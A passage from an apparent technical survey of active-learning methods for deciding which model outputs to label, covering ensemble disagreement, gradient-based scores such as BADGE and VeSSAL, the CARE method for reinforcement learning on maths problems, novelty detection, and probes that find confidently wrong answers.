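Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derive mutual information as the amount a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly would mean updating the model once for every possible label of every candidate, which is 200,000 trial updates a day for 100,000 daily comparisons with two possible verdicts each. They show that the same number can be computed from the predictions alone. *A Note on "Assessing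 Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that researchers working on committees had already been using this quantity in a different form, as the average divergence of each member from the consensus.

Settles also describes a score called vote entropy, which depends only on which answer each member favours. This can bring back the problem with ambiguous cases. If half of the members give a condolence message a probability of 0.49 and the other half give it 0.51, the vote is evenly split and vote entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, but mutual information is below 0.001 bits because the members almost agree.

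High disagreement doesn't guarantee a useful label either. Settles notes that committees can be prone to querying outliers. A garbled message unlike anything else in the stream may split the ensemble, but its label won't help with other interactions. If all the members have learned the same mistake, they will agree on the wrong answer and both scores will be zero.

### How to afford an ensemble

A hundred separate copies of a reward model with nine billion parameters would have 900 billion parameters in total, and every copy would have to run on every interaction. The usual solution is to share the backbone, the large part of the network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. The backbone runs once per interaction, and many small heads each turn its output into a reward.

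*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses this design. It adds a 100-member ensemble to a nine-billion-parameter model, increasing the model's size by less than 5%.

Heads that train on the same labels could all end up making the same predictions, so designers need a way to keep them different. The simplest is to start each head with different random weights. Asghari and colleagues also build each head from two small networks and add their outputs. One network keeps its random starting weights, while training adjusts the other. The trained network can learn to compensate for the fixed one where there are plenty of labels, but elsewhere the fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different.

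Another method adds a penalty to the training loss for each head:

λ × ‖current weights − starting weights‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is meant to keep the heads apart, but it never compares one head with another. It holds each head near its own random starting point, and those points differ. If λ is too large, the heads can't fit the labels. If it is too small, they may all converge on the same predictions.

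A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so two heads whose rewards differ by a constant predict the same preferences but appear to disagree strongly. This matters for systems such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the heads' rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, recommends a second penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero. Asghari and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the variance of the predicted preference, in which the constants cancel.

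For each prompt, their system generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and requests a label for the pair with the highest value of this variance. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The model had not yet seen any preference labels, so the disagreement came from the heads' random weights and from differences in how the backbone represents the responses. The system still requests one label for every prompt, so it doesn't select which interactions to label.

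*RewardUQ* tested small heads against several alternatives, including ensembles that make small adjustments throughout the backbone. No method was consistently best. Small heads on a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model. The comparison measured accuracy and whether confidence matched it, but not how many labels each method would save. Heads that share a backbone also share its blind spots, which is one reason an ensemble of such heads may do no better than choosing interactions at random.

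### A grader that chooses its own training labels

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, use an ensemble to decide which solutions to maths problems need labels. Their system, ActPRM, trains a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step to find the first error. Labelling a solution takes a lot of work because someone has to check every step up to that error.

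ActPRM goes through the solutions once, in batches.

1. The heads estimate the probability that each step is correct.
2. The program checks every step up to the first one that the ensemble considers wrong, or every step if it finds no error. It selects the solution if, at any of these steps, the average prediction has less than 95% confidence in either verdict or the heads' standard deviation is above 0.005.
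3. A larger model labels the selected solutions in the batch.
4. The grader trains on those labels, and the program moves on to the next batch.

Suppose a solution has three steps, with average probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 of being correct. All three pass the confidence test. If the heads' standard deviation on the last step is 0.008, the program still requests a label because the limit is 0.005. That limit is very strict, and it can separate easy solutions from hard ones only if the heads usually agree almost exactly.

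The method in this experiment would also work on a stream, because the program never ranks the whole collection and decides on each batch before receiving the next. Duan and colleagues call the experiment pool-based because the solutions come from a stored collection, and they leave a truly online version to future work.

#### Results on 100,000 solutions

After using half of the label budget, ActPRM's grader reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. This matched a grader trained on labels for all 100,000 solutions and was about 0.03 higher than random selection. By the end of the pass, ActPRM had used 62.5% of the labels and scored 0.680.

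These results come from the best of the 12 combinations of the two thresholds that Duan and colleagues tried. Most of the others also did better than random selection with the same number of labels. The reported result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared the combinations by their ProcessBench scores. The thresholds also don't enforce a labeling budget. In this case the thresholds selected more than half of the solutions, and an operator who can label only 1% of interactions would need much looser ones.

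In a separate test that used only the disagreement threshold, adding more heads improved the grader until the benefit levelled off at about 32.

Using both thresholds worked better than using either alone. This is surprising if low confidence without disagreement only indicates ambiguity, as with the condolence message. One possible explanation is that a step in a maths solution is usually either right or wrong, so few labels are wasted on ambiguous cases. Another is that heads on a shared backbone sometimes agree about a step that none of them has learned to judge, and the confidence threshold would catch some of these steps. Like other confidence scores, the one used here can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, although Duan and colleagues call it a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

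#### Selecting from a million solutions

Duan and colleagues then used the trained grader to filter 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 for labelling, which avoided labelling the other 47%. Further training on the selected solutions raised the grader's F1 score to 0.750, compared with 0.743 for UniversalPRM, the best earlier grader of similar size.

To check whether selection helped, they randomly drew 256,000 of the selected solutions and another 256,000 from the whole collection. The same model labelled both sets, and training on the selected solutions gave consistently better results.

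Duan and colleagues also estimate that ActPRM's labels cost 20% as much as UniversalPRM's, but selection explains little of this difference, because ActPRM used 624,000 labelled solutions over both stages and UniversalPRM used 690,000. Most of the saving comes from labelling each solution with one judgement instead of four.

All of ActPRM's labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that wrote about 1,900 tokens per solution. It scored 0.816 on ProcessBench, so it was better than the grader being trained on its labels but still made mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the method reduced computing, but doesn't test how much it would reduce the number of labels needed from human experts.

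*OPV* (2025) describes a similar grader that learns from human experts. It judges each solution several times, instead of using an ensemble, and counts how many verdicts agree. The experts receive the solutions with the least agreement, mark the first error and explain it.

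## Can the effect of a label on the model be predicted before paying for it?

Uncertainty and disagreement measure how doubtful a prediction is, but labeling a doubtful case doesn't always change the model much. With the learning method that Cui and colleagues mainly studied, a mistake right at the decision boundary barely changes the classifier. A third type of selection score estimates how much a label would change the model. This is difficult because the change depends on the label, which isn't known yet.

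### Expected gradient length

Most models learn by gradient descent. Training turns each label into a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the size and direction of the adjustment to every weight. Settles, Craven and Ray, in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, propose estimating the gradient's length before making a query. The program computes the gradient for each possible label and averages the lengths, using the model's predicted chance of each label as the weight:

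score = Σ P(label) × ‖gradient for that label‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Settles notes that the gradient on the existing labels should be near zero once the model has finished training on them, so the program only needs the gradient for the new example.

Logistic regression makes it easy to see which inputs score highly. The model gives label 1 a probability p. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient has length (1 − p)‖x‖ if the label is 1 and p‖x‖ if it is 0, where x is the input's list of features. The average is

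p(1 − p)‖x‖ + (1 − p)p‖x‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖x‖.

The factor 2p(1 − p) measures uncertainty and is highest at p = 0.5. The factor ‖x‖ doesn't depend on the prediction. An input with p = 0.9 and ‖x‖ = 5 scores 0.9, while one with p = 0.5 and ‖x‖ = 1 scores 0.5. If the features are word counts, the first input could be a customer message with a whole contract pasted into it. That message would outrank a short complaint, even though the model is 90% confident about the message and gives the complaint's two possible labels equal probability.

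The label on the long message would move the weights further. Whether this helps depends on how many other interactions share its features, and Settles warns that the method may therefore select outliers. One remedy he describes is to multiply the score by the input's average similarity to the other unlabelled inputs. If that similarity is 0.1 for the contract and 0.4 for the complaint, the scores become 0.09 and 0.20, and the complaint comes first. On a stream, the program could compare each input with recent interactions. Scaling all inputs to the same length would also remove the preference for large ones, but the ranking would then be the same as in uncertainty sampling.

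The score also depends on the training loss. Settles and his co-authors trained with squared error. With that loss, the same calculation for a single input gives 2p²(1 − p)²‖x‖. The contract then scores 0.08 and the complaint 0.125, so their order reverses without any weighting.

For preference comparisons, the formula applies to the last layer of a reward model if x is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses. A pair of nearly identical responses then scores close to zero, whereas uncertainty sampling would rank it first because the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

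Settles and colleagues tested the score on 1,500 photographs, each divided into about 30 segments. The model started with 40 photos labelled for whether they contained a certain object, and the program chose which segments to ask about. After 100 queries, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a photo with the object above one without it) had risen by 0.068 with random selection, 0.092 with uncertainty sampling and 0.095 with expected gradient length. On newsgroup posts, the gains were 0.008, 0.055 and 0.055. Predicting the change in the model was clearly better than random selection, but hardly better than uncertainty sampling.

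### Gradients in neural networks

In a large neural network, calculating a full gradient for every possible label of every interaction takes too much computation. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced BADGE, which calculates the gradient only for the network's last layer and only for the model's most probable label.

In the earlier example, a grading model gives a reply probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% of being correct, incomplete or wrong. If z is the list of numbers that enters the last layer, the gradient's length for label y is √(Σp² + 1 − 2p_y) × ‖z‖.

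| Label | Predicted probability | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.65 ‖z‖ |
| Incomplete | 40% | 0.79 ‖z‖ |
| Wrong | 10% | 1.10 ‖z‖ |

The most likely label always gives the shortest last-layer gradient, so BADGE's figure is a lower bound on the gradient's true length. The expected length here would be 0.75 ‖z‖, which is close to BADGE's figure. But the bound can be much too low when the model is confidently wrong. If a model is 99% sure in a choice between two labels, the gradient's length is 0.014 ‖z‖ when the model is right and 1.40 ‖z‖ when it is wrong. BADGE uses only the first number, so it gives confident errors very low scores.

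The gradient's direction also helps avoid picking near-duplicates. The 500 failures from one bug would have nearly identical gradients. BADGE picks a batch one case at a time, choosing each case with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Once one of the 500 is in the batch, BADGE is unlikely to pick the others, even if no verdict has come back yet.

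Ash and colleagues compared seven selection methods, including random choice, in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. It performed about as well as simple margin sampling in batches of 100 or 1,000, and better in batches of 10,000. An operator who retrains after every few hundred labels may therefore gain little by using BADGE instead of margin sampling.

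### A single pass over a stream

BADGE needs the whole collection of unlabelled cases at once. Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to streams. They had in mind devices such as headsets that recognise household objects, where the program has to ask the user about an object while the user is still handling it. Their method, VeSSAL, uses the same gradients g and sets the query probability to

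q × gᵀΣ⁻¹g / (average of gᵀΣ⁻¹g over the stream so far),

with a maximum of 1. Here q is the share of interactions that the operator wants to label, and Σ is a matrix that summarises the gradients already selected for the current batch. The quantity gᵀΣ⁻¹g is large when a gradient is long and points in a direction that the selected ones don't cover. Dividing by the average keeps the overall query rate near q.

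Suppose 90% of a stream comes from one billing bug and 10% from questions about drug doses. The two kinds have gradients of equal length at right angles. The program has already selected nine bug cases and one dose question, so gᵀΣ⁻¹g is 1/9 for another bug case and 1 for another dose question, which averages 0.2 over the stream. With q at 1%, the program queries 0.56% of bug cases and 5% of dose questions. The next label is therefore equally likely to go to either kind, and the overall rate is still 1%.

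VeSSAL gives every interaction with a nonzero gradient some chance of selection, but that chance depends on the square of the gradient's length. An interaction at 99% confidence is 2,500 times less likely to be selected than an otherwise similar one at 50%. Importance weights could be used in principle, but a few would be enormous.

Saran and colleagues tested VeSSAL on three standard image collections and on about 11,900 headset images of household objects. It was the best of the stream-based methods, and only BADGE did better overall. The top methods kept their ranking when the researchers sorted the images to make the stream drift. VeSSAL's computing time stayed almost constant as batches grew, while the computing time of methods that need the whole collection rose steeply. Replacing the running average with a fixed multiplier led to far too many queries or far too few.

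The test was easier than a real stream in one respect, because images that VeSSAL skipped in one round were available again in the next to allow a comparison with pool-based methods. The method also assumes a fixed set of possible labels. The matrix Σ can also be an obstacle, because its size grows with the square of the number of entries in the gradient. For the headset images, which had 43 possible labels, Saran and colleagues compressed each gradient to 2,560 numbers. A reward model with a single output would have a much smaller last layer than a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

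Later work has mostly selected cases from stored collections. Khosravani and Zilles (2026), in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning*, score a case by how far its gradient lies from the average gradient of the labelled data. Their method typically did better than entropy, but its accuracy was comparable overall to that of standard methods, including BADGE. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes pool-based selection as the dominant setting and leaves streams for future work.

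### When a large change is not a useful one

A label can change the model a lot without improving it. *Unsupervised Active Learning via Natural Feature Progressive Framework* (2025) points out that noisy examples and highly informative ones can both produce large gradients. For example, votes on the two condolence messages cause large updates that cancel out over many labels.

Mistaken labels are worse, because they cause the largest updates where the model is most clearly right. If a model correctly gives one of two labels a 99% probability and the grader clicks the other by accident, the update is 99 times as long as the update the correct label would have caused. If the model is 99% confident on each of 10,000 interactions and 100 of its answers are wrong, graders who slip 1% of the time will correct 99 of the wrong answers but also mark 99 right answers as wrong. Half of the labels that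 contradict the model will be mistakes. There are fewer than 200 such labels, so getting a second opinion on each of them costs little.

The length of an update also doesn't account for how the model would have changed without the label. Some systems train on their own best guess when they have no label. If that guess is right, training on the true label produces the same update, however long the gradient is.

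### Comparing the guess with the true answer

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) build a selection score around this comparison in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They train language models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program normally gives a reward of 1 to those that match the true answer and 0 to the rest. If there is no true answer to check against, the program can use the model's most common answer instead.

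Training on majority answers alone worked at first and then collapsed. Each wrong majority answer made the same mistake more common in the next round, so the majority answers became less accurate, and then the scores fell sharply. When Wang and colleagues removed the problems whose majority answer was wrong, training was stable.

#### The corrective advantage gap

The training method converts the eight rewards into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the advantages that the true answer would give and those that the majority answer gives:

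gap = ‖A_true − A_majority‖.

In one problem from the paper, the model has to work out how many games a player lost. Two of its eight answers are 3, which is tied for the most common answer, and the program picks 3 as the majority answer. The true answer is 6, which the model gave once. When the majority answer is the label, each 3 has an advantage of 1.73 and each other answer has −0.58. When the true answer is the label, the 6 has an advantage of 2.65 and each other answer has −0.38. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of eight advantages is 4.41.

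Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the upper limit on how closely the two updates can agree. In the simplest case, where the eight answers affect the weights equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the updates is 1 − gap²/16. For this problem the cosine is −0.22, so training on the majority answer would move the model slightly away from where training on the true answer would take it.

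The gap is zero whenever the majority is right. It reaches its maximum of 5.66 when five answers share the same mistake and the other three are right, because the two updates then point in opposite directions. If all eight answers are wrong, the true answer gives no learning signal. The gap is then 2.83, and buying the label only prevents a harmful update.

#### Predicting the gap

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses two small neural networks to predict the gap. The networks use information available before the query, including the language model's internal representations, the lengths of the answers and how the answers divide into groups. For each batch of problems, CARE works as follows.

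1. The first network estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. The most reliable problems, 25% of the batch in most of the experiments, train the model on the majority answer. The program scales down each update according to the estimated chance.
2. For the remaining problems, the second network predicts how many of the minority answers are right. The program converts this prediction into an expected gap.
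3. The program buys true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. It drops all the other problems.

CARE trains both the language model and the two networks on the purchased answers. Because it ranks the problems within a batch, it is a form of window-based selection.

#### Results with a 20% budget

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, in percent, for three sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

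| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, highest entropy among answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, lowest answer probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20% true, largest actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
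| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the performance gap between majority answers and full labelling. On logic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with full labelling, compared with 10.5% when the program randomly chose which problems to label. But the 20% limit applies to each batch, and the maths training went through the problems twice, so CARE could have requested labels for up to 40% of the distinct maths problems.

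Choosing which problems to label at random, by entropy or by answer probability gave almost no improvement over labeling none, and training still collapsed. This happened even in a test that limited these rules to problems where the majority answer was wrong. A likely reason entropy failed is that it is highest when all eight answers differ, and in many of those problems none of the answers may be right. A five-to-three split, which can have the largest gap, has fairly low entropy.

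CARE's lead comes partly from how it handled the problems whose answers it didn't buy. It dropped most of them, while the other methods trained on majority answers for all of theirs. The other methods improved when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the purchased answers. Better selection can't explain the whole lead, because CARE also did better than selection by the actual gap, which CARE can only estimate. Selection still mattered, since CARE did worse when it bought answers at random from the problems left after the first step.

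CARE added about 8% to the training time compared with random selection, in a test where neither method saved time on dropped problems. The overhead would be larger for a deployed chatbot, because the chatbot normally writes one reply and CARE needs eight. The experiments covered only maths and logic, used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and took the correct answers from the datasets. If a human grader gave a wrong label, it would harm the training of both the language model and the two networks that choose what to label next.

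## How can selection find new kinds of input and confident errors?

Uncertainty, disagreement and gradient scores all depend on the model's predictions, so they tend to miss inputs on which the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. For example, an image classifier trained only on dogs with dark fur and cats with light fur may confidently label a white dog as a cat. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses white dogs to illustrate such errors, and notes that methods designed for low-confidence errors, including active learning, can't find them.

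The prediction for the white dog has a large margin, the models in an ensemble trained on the same photos probably all classify it as a cat, and BADGE's gradient for the label "cat" is close to zero. Uncertainty sampling can also leave a whole region unexplored, as in Cohn and colleagues' example of the two triangles. In a similar test in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020), uncertainty sampling would have selected candidates from a region with no labels only after using up all the others.

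More training data of the same kind can make this worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, estimated the epistemic uncertainty of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the versions of the model that fitted the data became more alike, so the estimate became less useful for recognising when an image showed something else.

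A novelty score measures how far an input is from the inputs that already have labels. It doesn't use the model's confidence, so an input can score highly even if the model is certain about it.

### Three measures of novelty

Novelty scores usually work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an input, with similar inputs getting similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. Suppose a shop has labelled four refund questions. Two are about shop purchases, at positions 0 and 1, and two are about online orders, at 9 and 10. Two new questions then arrive, one at 5 about an order placed online and collected in the shop, and an unusually worded one at 12 about an online order.

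- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest labelled input, or to the k-th closest. With k = 1 it is 4 for the first question and 2 for the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies this measure to embeddings scaled to length 1 and flags an input if the distance passes a threshold.
- Distance from class centres compares the input with the average of each class. The usual formula is the minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c), where z is the embedding, μ_c is the class average and Σ describes how widely the data spread in each direction. Here the refund class has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the two questions lie 0 and 1.5 standard deviations away. The formula gives the squares of these numbers, 0 and 2.4.
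- Density measures how common labelled inputs are around the new one. Within 3 units of the first question there are none, and within 3 units of the second there are two.

Nearest-neighbour distance and density both rank the collection question as newer. The class-centre measure ranks it as perfectly familiar because it treats refunds as a single cluster around 5, even though there are no labelled examples there. A density estimate can give the same wrong result if it fits one bell curve to all four points.

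Density scores have another weakness, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for familiar inputs centred on 0 and one for new inputs centred on 2. An input at −3 is rarer among familiar inputs than one at 2, so a density score rates it as more likely to be new. But if familiar and new inputs are equally common, an input at 2 is about seven times as likely to be new as familiar, while an input at −3 is about 3,000 times as likely to be familiar as new. A density score can't account for this unless someone already knows what the new inputs look like.

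Like BADGE, a novelty score can avoid near-duplicates even when labels come late, because the program can count an input as covered as soon as it requests the label.

### Calling an expert outside the known region

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a complete rule for a system that sorts users' questions into classes, where every question in a class has the same answer. For each question, the system either calls an expert, who gives the correct class, or guesses and gets no feedback on whether it was right.

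The program keeps the convex hull of each class's labelled points. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If a new question falls inside a hull, the program guesses that class, and if it falls outside every hull, the program calls the expert.

This is safe if the class regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The hull of some points in a convex region can't extend beyond the region, so every guess is correct. Suppose reviewers have judged that a chatbot can handle refund claims of £15 and £40 and that claims of £90 and £200 need a person. The program lets the chatbot handle a £25 claim and calls the expert about £65. It also calls the expert about £5, which Cohn and colleagues' disagreement rule would treat as settled. The program makes more calls than that rule, but its check is fast because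 a standard optimisation method can determine whether a point is in a hull without constructing the hull.

If the regions aren't convex, the rule can fail without anyone noticing. In the refund example, the hull of the four labelled questions runs from 0 to 10 and includes the collection question at 5. If orders collected in the shop need a different answer, the program gets every such question wrong and never calls the expert about any of them.

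#### The cost over time

Réveillard and colleagues measure regret, which is how much less reward the program earns than a system that always knows the right class. In their experiments, a correct guess earns 1 point, an expert call loses 1 and a wrong guess loses 10. Each call therefore adds 2 to the regret and each wrong guess adds 11, so guessing is better than calling the expert when the chance of error is below about 18%.

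For one-dimensional embeddings, they prove that the hull rule's regret is at most

2(β − α) N ln(T + 1),

where β is the reward for a correct guess, α the reward for an expert call (a negative number), N the number of classes and T the number of questions. With 5 classes and 5,000 questions, this comes to 170. The measured regret was 142 when questions were spread evenly. In one dimension, no other rule can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor.

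In d dimensions, the bound grows as (log T)^d, or as (log T)^(d−1) if all embeddings have length 1, as text embeddings usually do. These bounds assume that questions arrive independently from a fixed distribution that covers the whole space. In simulations with evenly spread questions, the number of expert calls shows that the bounds are useful only for very long streams.

| Dimensions | Expert calls in 5,000 questions |
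|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 4 | 1,476 |
| 10 | 4,725 |
| 50 | 4,981 |

The counts leave out calls made before every class had appeared. With 50 dimensions, the program never made a guess. A hull needs at least d + 1 points to have any volume, and the number of points it needs to fill much of a region grows exponentially with d. For d = 50, e^d is about 5 × 10²¹, and at 100,000 questions a day, that many questions would take more than 100 trillion years to arrive.

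#### Class centres for shorter streams

For streams of up to e^d questions, Réveillard and colleagues propose a centre-based rule. The program calls the expert on every question until it has enough examples of each class to locate the class centres. From then on, it assigns each question to the nearest centre and makes no more calls. The number of examples it needs per class is

(108σ² / δ²)(d + 2 ln T),

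where σ measures the spread within a class and δ is the smallest estimated gap between two centres. The regret is at most

8.2(β − α)(ln N + 1)/p_min + 2(β − γ)(N + 1),

where p_min is the share of questions in the rarest class and γ is the reward for a wrong guess. If all classes are equally common, this grows as N log N, and it doesn't depend on the length of the stream. The proof requires compact, widely separated classes, with a squared gap between centres of at least 80σ²d.

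The centre-based rule saves labels by not searching for new inputs. If a new kind of question appears after the program has stopped calling the expert, the program gives it the answer of the nearest class.

A third rule keeps the hulls but allows more guessing. The program guesses the class with the nearest hull if the distance to it is at most τ times the distance to the next nearest hull. At τ = 0 this is the original hull rule, and at τ = 1 the program always guesses once it has an example of every class. Réveillard and colleagues have no regret bound for values of τ between 0 and 1. The ratio also doesn't quite measure novelty. A question 20 units from one hull and 25 from the next has a ratio of 0.8, so with τ = 0.9 the program guesses, even if 20 units is a very large distance for that data.

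#### Results on real questions

The main test used 7,365 questions from Quora, divided into 1,103 groups so that one answer would serve every question in a group. The program started with one labelled example per group and then handled the other 6,262 questions. The table gives the regret with embeddings from Mistral E5, a language model with seven billion parameters.

| Rule | Regret |
|---|---|
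| Call the expert every time | 12,524 |
| Class centres, best setting | 3,289 |
| Class centres updated with the program's own guesses | 2,442 |
| Hulls with τ = 0.9 | 836 |
| Nearest labelled question with τ = 0.9 | 921 |

A regret of 836 corresponds to at most 418 expert calls, or 7% of the questions. The centre-based rule did best with a setting that never called the expert, so all its regret came from about 300 wrong guesses. The rule had too little data for the number of groups. With 1,103 equally common classes, its theoretical regret bound is about 169,000, more than thirteen times the regret from always calling the expert.

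The hulls added little. The distance to the nearest labelled question worked about as well, and slightly better with another embedding model, E5. Réveillard and colleagues explain that hulls fill almost none of the space when embeddings have so many dimensions. An operator could therefore use the simpler nearest-neighbour distance.

The choice of τ mattered more. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the hull rule's regret from 1,476 to 836. The best value was 0.9 on the Quora questions, 0.8 on a set of factual questions and 0.3 on questions from technical forums. The reported results use the best value in hindsight, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Mistral E5 was the best embedding model on the Quora questions, but Nomic, with about one-seventieth as many parameters, did better on the other two sets.

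### Why new inputs and errors differ

An operator who wants to find errors can waste labels on new inputs that the model handles well. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened a classifier's test images. At one level of brightening, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If a novelty detector had flagged all these images for labeling, about four out of five labels would have confirmed a correct answer.

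A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector in 18 tests where the new images belonged to classes the classifier hadn't been trained on. In most of the tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar kinds of image. Drift can cause the same problem. When a shop shortens its refund period, customers' questions look the same as before, so a novelty score can't detect that the old answer is now wrong.

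The result also depends on whether the embedding represents the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance from class centres to detect images of dogs. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Training had not required the classifier to separate cats from dogs, so its embedding mixed them together. Similarly, a classifier that relies on fur colour may place the white dog among the cats, so the dog could go undetected.

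Larger models trained on more varied data have better embeddings, but they still have this problem. Li and colleagues also found that the class-centre measure improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most relevant directions in the embedding. Those directions differed for each kind of new input, and finding them required examples of that kind. A deployed system can get such examples by having people label some of the inputs it receives.

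### Using labels from deployment

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) has people label every image that a detector flags as new, plus a random 20% of the images it accepts as familiar. Each new image found in this sample therefore counts five times in the estimate of how many are wrongly accepted. The program uses this estimate to set a threshold that should keep the share of new images wrongly accepted below 5%. It also retrains the novelty score from time to time on the new images found so far.

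In tests on a stable stream, the method kept this share below 5%, and in some it accepted over 40% more familiar images than a method that adjusted only the threshold. When the new images changed to a kind harder to recognise, the share temporarily rose above 5%. In one such test, it initially rose further than with a fixed score, because the retrained score had specialised in the earlier kind.

The method needs many labels. One in five images in the main tests was new, so even with a perfect detector the method would need labels for all the new images and a fifth of the rest, or 36% of the stream. Yamada and colleagues also assume that the labels are always correct.

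In *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a program can request labels for up to 5% of medical images. It requests a label when an image's novelty score falls just on the familiar side of the estimated boundary between familiar and new. It stores the labelled images and adjusts the scores of later images that resemble them, without retraining the model. The tests used existing dataset labels in place of doctors' judgements.

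Ye and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many new images it also accepted. Labeling images the program selected lowered the average over four collections from 72.6% to 60.3%. Labeling randomly chosen images, and using the labels in the same way, lowered it to 62.5%, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from having labels at all. On one collection, random choice did better than selection, with 17.9% against 22.4%.

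Novelty can also help to decide which labels to use. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), an engineer reviews images that a factory-inspection system has misclassified, and the system adds the corrections to its stored examples. For six of fifteen product categories, the corrections did not help or made the system worse, because they added examples of things the memory already covered. Adding only sufficiently new examples removed the harm in five of the six, but made the gains smaller in some other categories. For toothbrushes, AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.927, compared with 0.972 when all corrections were added.

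### Finding confident errors on familiar inputs

Even a well-calibrated model makes about ten errors in 1,000 answers given with 99% confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore recommends searching for kinds of input where errors are more common than the model's confidence implies. Finding 100 errors among those 1,000 answers, for example, would reveal a problem. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* puts similar inputs into groups and searches them with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several groups and gradually favours those where it finds confident errors more often.

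Another approach is to look for signs of error in the model's internal state. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions. An answer counted as confident if eight further attempts at the same question all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

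Wang trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether an answer was correct. One probe used activations from just before the model began its answer, and the other averaged them over the whole answer. Wang compared the probes with two rules based on the model's outputs. One used the model's reply when asked whether its answer was true, and the other combined that reply with the token probabilities. The table shows the share of confident errors that each approach found when people reviewed the 20% of answers it ranked as most suspicious.

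| Model | Output-based rules | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23–25% | 38–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11% | 26–30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 33–34% |

Reviewing a random 20% of answers would find about 20% of the confident errors. The output-based rules were therefore barely better than random choice for two models and much worse for Llama, where they mostly selected visibly uncertain answers. The probes did better on all three models but still missed at least 60% of confident errors.

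The averaged probe had its largest advantage on sign errors and on answers where the model found the right figures but miscalculated the result. The probe that ran before the model began its answer found about as many confident errors, which suggests that part of the signal is the difficulty of the question. Some of the signal may also come from superficial features of the text, since a probe on a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for the averaged probe on confident answers.

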